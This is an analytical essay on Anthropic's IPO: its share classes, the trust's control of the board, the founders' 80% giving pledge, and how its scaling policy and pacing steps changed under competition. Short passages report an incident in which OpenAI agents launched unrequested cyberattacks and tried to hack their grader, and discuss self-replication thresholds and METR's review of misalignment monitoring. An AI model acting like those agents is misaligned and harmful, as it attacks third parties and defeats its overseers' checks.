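
*Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) gives three measures of the Amodeis' pay for 2025. Each sibling's salary was $654,167. Anthropic valued their stock and options at about $13 million for accounting purposes, a figure companies generally calculate at the time of the grant. Those grants would be worth about $330 million if investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion.

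The gap is so wide because investors' valuation of Anthropic rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. At the IPO price, the $330 million falls to roughly $230 million, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. The $13 million is the best guide to what the board thought it was paying, but the larger sums are a better guide to the Amodeis' incentives today.

In July 2026 Anthropic raised Dario and Daniela Amodei's salaries to $1.4 million each. During the year it had also granted each sibling about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units (RSUs). At $83 a share, each sibling's RSUs alone were worth about $244 million. The RSUs vest quarterly over several years and depend only on the Amodeis staying at the company, whereas Musk's awards at SpaceX depend on market-value targets. The Amodeis therefore have no special reason to take big risks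 when the company is just short of a target, but the reported terms don't reward safety either.

A 1% change in the share price changes the value of Dario Amodei's stake by $200 million, or about 143 years of his salary. If he gave away 80% of his shares, the same change would move the value of the rest by $40 million, or 28 years of his salary.

### Votes, class by class

Anthropic has five classes of stock, labelled A, E, F, N and T. Only Class A is on sale to the public.

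| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
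| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Ordinary investors have very little say. Anthropic told them in the S-1 that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". A shareholder's proposal backed by 80% of Class A votes would have only 39.9% of the total, so it would fail if the founders opposed it. The exception is when most of the founders can't agree with one another, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Class F votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the proposal would pass with 80%.

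Founders of technology companies often keep control in a similar way. Jay Ritter, the finance professor who defended SpaceX's share sale, found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed slightly. Founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes and investors will still buy, so this difference doesn't show that founder control makes companies perform better.

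Anthropic is more unusual in giving most board seats to a trust. The trustees cannot have a financial stake in the company. They choose four of its seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. In October 2026 the trust had four members and one empty seat:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
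- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The S-1 lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees should have, yet none of these four is known mainly for work on it. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI companies closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Outsiders with broad experience may be well placed to judge whether managers are keeping their promises. But on technical questions, such as whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities, the trustees would have to rely heavily on Anthropic's staff.

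Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier thought this might preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

The trust had not always used all of its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported in early October that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie under Anthropic's charter at the time. Until someone filled the seat, the trust's directors could not outvote the other three.

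It is also unclear who would decide whether to hold back a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Frazier had seen no explicit rule that management must defer to the board on releases. OpenAI's agreement with California is clearer because it gives a named committee the power to stop a release. Anthropic's trustees could replace directors who ignored them, and the new directors could replace the chief executive, but that would be a slow and drastic way to settle a dispute over a release date. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place if the company missed a revenue target.

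### How the trust can be overruled

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The agreement that governs the trust was not public when loops examined the company's structure in October. Anthropic's charter did not give stockholders this power, and converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of stock. From this, loops inferred that any way of overruling the trustees had to be in the agreement.

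The IPO made employees important to the question of who controls Anthropic. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described plans for a special class of employee stock, which became Class E, that would carry tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, while outside investors would need the founders' support to do so.

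There is a good argument for some override of the trustees, who choose their own successors and answer to no voters. Without a check, three or four people who proved foolish or came under someone else's influence could direct a company worth $1.5 trillion. Employees may also be a better check than investors, since they know the technology and many joined because they cared about its risks.

Founders and employees own a great deal of stock, so they would be most tempted to overrule the trust after it made an expensive decision. OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat and would also have a formal vote.

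### What happens as founders leave

The Class F share disappears once its holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so three founders can keep control after the other four leave. Each member has one vote. If a simple majority decides, two of the three remaining members could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

A founder can stay a member while keeping as little as 2% of the Class A shares they held at the IPO (Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). For Dario Amodei, that is at most 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at $83 a share. Anthropic's founders could therefore give away almost all their shares without weakening their control, although founders often say they must keep their shares to protect the company from outsiders.

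After the Class F share goes, public investors' votes will count for more, but the trust will still choose most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, so investors can vote on only about a third of the seats each year. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this system because it makes boards less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic has long worried about hostile groups gaining control of powerful AI, and staggered terms would slow a takeover.

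Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage. The trustees would then have real power for the first time, but without the seven founders, who understand the technology and share a history. The trustees' choice of successors over the next decade may therefore matter more than anything they decide while the founders are there.

### The promise to give away 80%

Dario Amodei set out the founders' pledge in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. He noted that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of the US economy, or roughly $600 billion at today's scale, and that Musk had passed this mark before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. Amodei's main concern was that very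 rich people can buy political influence, while ordinary workers may lose theirs if the economy no longer needs their labour.

By that standard, Amodei's $20 billion is modest, at about a thirtieth of the Rockefeller figure. The seven founders together hold about $140 billion, so the 80% they have pledged is worth about $112 billion. In October, Sataua valued the same number of shares at nearly $80 billion, using the price in the last private funding round.

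The pledge has no legal force. In the S-1, Anthropic described the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. Donors sometimes have good reasons to wait, since $112 billion is hard to spend well and they may regret committing early. But a founder who wanted to remove all doubt about giving could irrevocably transfer the shares to a charitable foundation and choose the grants later.

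Amodei has done this on a small scale. He has put 4.6 million shares, which are not counted in the table, into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity where the donor recommends grants. Those shares were worth about $380 million at the IPO price, or just under 2% of what he would otherwise own. He can't take them back, but he still votes them under an agreement with the funds. Such funds have no minimum yearly payout, so the money may take years to reach a working charity.

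Employees' giving is further along, with about half of Anthropic's staff taking part in a programme in which the company matches donated shares, in some cases three for one. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion cost for the matching programme in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without that non-cash charge, its operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion.

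The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the IPO, though they may be able to sell some after about six months. No one will therefore be able to tell much about how seriously they take the pledge until 2027 at the earliest. A useful sign would be whether they transfer large blocks of shares soon after the restrictions end or wait for a better price.

### Does giving money away remove the incentive?

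A founder who expects to keep only a fifth of their shares under the pledge has, on paper, 80% less to gain personally from a higher share price. In the economists' model of measured and unmeasured tasks, this is like a smaller reward for growth, so the founder should have more effort to spare for safety.

The reduction is smaller if the founders care about where the money goes. If Amodei values a dollar spent on curing disease as much as a dollar of his own, a rise in the share price would matter as much to him as to an owner who kept everything. It might even matter more, since he has little personal use for a twentieth billion but could do a lot of good with it. Generosity may also make risks easier to justify, because someone who would be ashamed to rush a product for personal gain might do it to fund a malaria programme.

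The pledge is better evidence of the founders' motives than of how they will act when safety and growth conflict. Selfish founders would not be preferable, because they would have the same incentive to pursue growth without the good the pledge could do.

### Giving as a form of power

Donors who give this much can also change what other people work on. The political scientist Rob Reich argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power that is mostly unaccountable and helped by tax breaks. The founders' $112 billion equals about 18% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. Spread over ten years, it would be less than 2% of national giving a year, which is unlikely to dominate charity as a whole.

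Research on AI's risks and policy is a small field. If the founders put even 5% of the money into it, they would probably become the main funders of many groups that evaluate Anthropic's models, criticise its conduct or advise governments on how to regulate it. Those groups could become a little less critical of Anthropic even if nobody threatened them. The founders could reduce this problem by giving through independent bodies that choose the recipients, or by leaving groups that scrutinise Anthropic to other donors.

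The founders' values have already become a political issue. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that some founders have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, attacked a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei wrote that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Anyone who divides a limited health budget, including a government, has to make comparisons of this kind, even if they sound cold. Budowich's complaint has more force as a question about who should make them, since voters can at least remove a government whose priorities they dislike.

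Reich also thinks large private foundations have a place in a democracy, because they can pay for slow or unpopular experiments that governments and businesses avoid. In his essay, Amodei treats concentrated wealth as dangerous mainly because of the influence it brings. If the founders give their money to charity, they can't spend it on themselves, but they can still use it to influence society, and the Class F share preserves their influence over the company.

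### What Anthropic told investors about profit

On the first page of its S-1, Anthropic reminded investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests. Elsewhere in the filing, it mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz interprets the filing as a notice to investors that the company does not fully maximise profits. These warnings have little downside for Anthropic and protect it legally, because a shareholder who has read them will struggle to claim that the company hid its priorities.

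Mowshowitz nonetheless thinks the S-1 plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling its models as fairly ordinary, and says it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He argues that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. Anthropic did delay training its next model soon after the IPO, so the filing may have understated what it was prepared to do alone.

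The filing's tone matters because it may affect what investors expect later. If they bought shares believing that Anthropic would rarely sacrifice revenue, they will react badly when it does, and the employees' and founders' shares will lose value. A blunter filing might have lowered the IPO price, but it would have left the company freer to act on its warnings.

Anthropic has plenty of money to absorb a delay in the short run. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the IPO, which then raised nearly as much again. Its finances are tighter in the long run. According to Rijo, an amendment to the S-1 on 2 November put future purchases and leases, almost all for computing, at $895.4 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter, and the company needs that growth to continue for years.

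Anthropic's plan for growth also depends on a development that its own rules treat as dangerous. Mowshowitz says the core of its business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The November amendment warned that Anthropic "may imminently" reach what its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This would help the company meet investors' expectations but also trigger additional safety requirements.

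## Anthropic's safety commitments under competition

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe. In February 2026 it withdrew the unconditional version of that promise, citing competition. But in November, 12 days after pricing the largest IPO on record, it announced a delay to its next model. Its policies are unusually detailed and carry version numbers, so outsiders can track the changes.

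### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy dealt with catastrophes, meaning events that would not have happened without an AI model and that cause deaths on the scale of thousands or damage on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would either substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

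Each level required its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run it) well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. Before release, experts had to try hard to misuse the model and find no risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic became able to build models before it could meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling", delay the release, or both. It expected "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

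Anthropic said in a footnote that it would judge its models against a world without other companies' advanced AI. If a rival's model already posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies. It said it was adopting the rules unilaterally and called the pause commitment perhaps their "most notable aspect".

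After a few more revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described, in May 2025, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, divided the company's earlier promise into two parts. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the second is a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it would argue for the recommendations and try to set an example, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

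The gap between the two lists is widest for the most powerful models. One threshold concerns AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the recommendations, a developer at that threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans instead to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, search the logs for problems, and publish what it finds. These measures are useful, but a company could carry out all of them and still be unable to make that argument.

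Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party acting sensibly alone produces a result that none of them wants. Anthropic argued that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while others continued without good safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

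The revision also requires Anthropic to now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, at the highest threshold, to have at least one disinterested outside expert review it. A public roadmap sets safety goals that the company calls "not hard commitments" but promises to grade itself on. Anthropic also kept a conditional version of its old promise, saying it would follow the stricter standards if it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

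In a personal post defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably. Anthropic had encouraged that impression by presenting the pause as unilateral and as the most notable part of the policy.

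A promise that a company can rewrite still has some value, because openly breaking it would lose the company trust among staff and customers. The 2023 policy seems to have worked this way for two years. Anthropic credits it with forcing the company to build safeguards it might otherwise have put off, and level 3 protections were in place by the time of the revision. But the policy's unconditional pause was meant for the case in which safety work fell behind and stopping would be expensive. Anthropic removed the pause before that happened, so nobody found out whether the company would have honored it. Anthropic then issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026.

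### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had dealt with the same problem ten months earlier. In April 2025 it added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need at each level of dangerous capability. The clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

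| Policy | Promise about the company's own models | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release until safeguards are ready | The rival's model is no excuse |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Put safeguards in place for each level of capability | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on four conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Maintain existing protections, publish goals and risk reports | The stricter industry standards do not bind Anthropic |

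OpenAI's clause is narrower in one way, since its strict rule applies until a rival does something specific, whereas Anthropic reversed the default and applies its strictest standards only once it is confident about its rivals. But OpenAI's clause could let a single careless developer lower safeguards across the industry. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8, and a rival released a dangerous model at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. The requirement about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that requirement while under pressure to release.

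### Would stopping alone help?

Much of the disagreement over Anthropic depends on what other companies would do if it left the race to build powerful AI. Roger Dearnaley argued for the company's position using rough numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then leaving the race looks like a mistake.

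The conclusion needs two more numbers, which Dearnaley did not give. Let w be the chance that Anthropic would be first if it carried on, and q the chance that its stopping would lead everyone else to stop too. Counting a general stop as a success, the chances of a good outcome are:

carrying on: 0.8 × w + 0.6 × (1 − w)

stopping: q + 0.6 × (1 − q)

| Chance Anthropic would be first (w) | Good outcome if it carries on | Stopping is better if q is above |
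|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% | 25% |
| 25% | 65% | 12.5% |

With rivals this close, the case for carrying on is weaker than Dearnaley's two figures suggest. It is still fairly strong if you think, as many at Anthropic seem to, that competitors would take its customers and keep going. The formula overstates the case for stopping because it ignores that a general stop would postpone AI's benefits and might not last. It also overstates the case for carrying on because it treats the 80% and 60% as fixed, when Anthropic's own progress may be pushing everyone to move faster and take less care.

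There are also options between carrying on and leaving. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that one company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if the others did not follow. If the trial cut Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 40%, failure would mean a fall from 70% to 68%. The trial would then be worthwhile if the chance of others following was above about 6%. Irving admitted that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and that companies don't usually act on such evidence.

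Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against a strategy known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander supports a global pause, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thought the two sides differed less in practice than it seemed. But Mowshowitz put the burden of proof on the companies, arguing that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Alexander's fallback plan, in which the more careful companies race ahead and then use their lead to work on safety. Buterin argued that this is in practice the same as a cruder wish to dominate, because both start from the belief that "we are the good guys".

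The fallback plan also requires Anthropic to have a lead it can use. CA23 (2026), who thinks Anthropic is really following this plan, estimated in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that its lead might be less than a month by the time it mattered. CA23 also listed points in the company's favour, including that it has probably improved its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy.

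Amodei rejects the description. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that his "race to the top" means making good practices advantageous for companies, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Competition could plausibly improve safety this way without any agreement between rivals. It works best for practices that recruits can see and that cost little to copy. A company can copy a published safety test without falling behind, but matching a six-month pause would be far more expensive.

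Amodei admits that the strategy works better when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up AI development across the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluded that Anthropic leads its rivals to compete on both safety and speed. If Anthropic's safety standards are good enough, the gains in safety may justify the faster development. Mowshowitz thinks the standards are still badly inadequate. If he is right, the world gets faster AI development with safeguards that won't work.

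### The turn towards slowing down

Talk of slowing down became respectable in the AI industry in late summer 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic. He feared that such a swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

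More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Fortune (2026) observed that the two companies were competing to look more concerned about safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers to a more capable model.

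OpenAI reportedly slowed its own work that autumn. Dearnaley wrote that safety problems had forced the company into a delay about as long as Anthropic's, but cited no announcement, so the scope of the pause is uncertain. Unlike a company that stops beforehand, one that stops because something has gone wrong may have little choice, and its rivals may have no reason to copy it.

In his September essay, Amodei argued that commercial incentives make AI's risks more acute. He proposed first giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then having companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with some evaluators. The second step needs government help because antitrust law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing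 to hold back their products, makes some forms of coordination difficult.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the incentives and for that reason did not want him to set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race, preparing its IPO and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argued that the industry should not regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern was sincere. A slowdown can help the leading company because every company keeps its position. Amodei himself presented one benefit of coordinated pacing as not requiring developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage".

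### The steps of 30 November

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei listed steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

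Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work indefinitely. Nolan (2026) added in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

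The last step concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This wait is the only step Amodei explicitly called an experiment. He described all the steps as first moves that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time", so none yet has the formal standing that the pause had in the 2023 policy.

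Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The gap between that and 14 days roughly indicates how much competition weakens what Anthropic will do alone, though a company might also start small when trying out a new procedure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was almost lost for words at the 14-day wait. Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but now thought 85 would have been more accurate. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay that outcome whether or not its rivals do.

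Outsiders can't easily confirm that the pretraining delay was a real sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and be refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably speak up if Anthropic faked a pause after such a public statement. The embedded evaluators are well placed to settle this, if Anthropic lets them see its original training schedule and publish what they find.

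### How much delay, and at what cost

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, ran the announced steps through their model of AI progress, and Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

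| Step | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

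The pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff and models can keep testing ideas, improving existing models and writing better training code, all of which will benefit the next model when training starts. The waiting periods also lose much of their effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the 60-day wait he wants in law would provide about four extra months.

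The two sets of estimates use the same model, so their rough agreement isn't independent support. Lifland reports wide uncertainty and thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, which nobody has promised.

Counting days also leaves out the purpose of the pretraining delay, which is to secure the model's weights against theft. If Anthropic trained its model on schedule and a foreign government stole the weights, that government would catch up at once and would not be bound by Anthropic's safeguards. Six weeks of security work that prevented such a theft would be worth far more than three days. Anthropic has not published a standard that would let outsiders judge whether six weeks is enough.

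Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rough ceiling on the lost revenue comes from Anthropic's growth of 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If the delay pushed back the whole path of future sales by 6 weeks out of a 13-week quarter, revenue at any later date would be lower by this share:

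1 − 1.47^(−6/13) ≈ 16%

That would be about $2.8 billion, based on the third quarter's $17 billion. The real loss should be much smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models, and new models aren't the only reason its sales grow. It could be larger if big customers moved to a competitor in the meantime. The pause in releases could easily cost more than the pretraining delay, since it holds back products that might otherwise be earning money already.

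### Why the share price says little

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, and several headlines linked the rise to the essay. They closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Dario Amodei's stake gained about $3.5 billion on paper that day. The rise may suggest that investors reward caution, but it doesn't establish that they do.

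To measure how news affected a share, economists first subtract the movement they would have expected without it. If the whole market rose 2% that morning, and a young technology share typically moves twice as much as the market, then the market's rise accounts for 4 of the 7 percentage points. They then ask whether the remainder is larger than the share's usual daily swings. Anthropic had been trading for only six days, too few to establish what was usual, and the price had been volatile. It fell almost 10% in the two trading days after its debut. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that it dipped below the $83 offering price the following week, yet it ended that week at nearly $92.

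Investors had also heard rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way of defeating encryption. The company did not confirm them and some experts thought they were exaggerated, but a trader who believed them might have bought the shares because the technology sounded so powerful. Even investors reacting to the essay could have had different reasons. Some may have thought that a safer company would face fewer lawsuits and that stricter rules would hurt its rivals more, and others may have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks.

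The rise is weak evidence against the idea that investors punish every delay for safety. It can't show how they would react to a six-month delay, or to one that came with a missed revenue target.

### METR's reviews

Since February's revision, Anthropic's policy has depended less on a fixed rule for stopping and more on published reasoning that outsiders can check. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of some of that reasoning, the part of Anthropic's risk report in which the company argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour.

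METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

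Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critic see those examples and publish a critical verdict. A company interested only in appearances would have chosen a gentler reviewer. But the conclusion is uncomfortable, because reassurance that depends on models being limited won't last as they improve. In November, after Anthropic invited it to examine internal data and interview staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

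A doubling by METR's measure differs from the similar threshold in version 3.0 of the policy, at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. METR compared 2026 with 2025 on one kind of task, while the policy covers AI progress in general and uses the average pace from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Still, a company that doubles its pace in a year probably has little time left to build safeguards that don't depend on its models' weaknesses.

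### Critics and departures

Some of the sharpest criticism of Anthropic now comes from former allies. Several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026, and some argued that it had pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, said in a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to the protesters.

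In September a television interviewer asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, complains that Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation and insisted that it was not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that account almost immediately. So8res does not claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you can do it more safely than others. But he argues that people who do so must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to, and that Anthropic's leaders have not.

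A resignation over safety is fairly good evidence that the person is sincere, since they usually give up a lot of money. It is weaker evidence about the company, because satisfied staff don't usually make public statements, and someone who thinks the technology shouldn't exist will object to any company that builds it. METR's findings are more useful here because they concern what Anthropic does.

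Amodei replied to the critics in October with a list of decisions that had cost the company something. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that these included holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. Mowshowitz (2026) accepted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic sometimes takes bold stands at substantial cost and at other times does deeply disappointing things. The staff transfers in November are a further answer to the critics and harder to dismiss than an essay, because engineers who work on security for a year are not making the next model more capable.

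These measures do not address the deeper objection of the statement's supporters and the protesters, who mostly doubt that anyone can build such systems safely at the current pace. Amodei believes it is possible and has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Lifland and colleagues, whose position is between the two, welcomed the essay but think a slowdown of many years is needed, far longer than the American lead over China. They therefore want a pause in AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If they are right, even a company that kept every promise in the 2023 policy could not have made up for the lack of an international agreement.

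### The lawsuit of 12 November

On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites repeated warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

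A court order would bind all five defendants at once, so it could solve the collective action problem that Anthropic described in February, at least among them. It would not bind developers in China, and a judge may well be reluctant to halt an industry over a harm that hasn't happened. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid was unwilling to ban even infinite scroll on Meta's apps when rivals could keep it.

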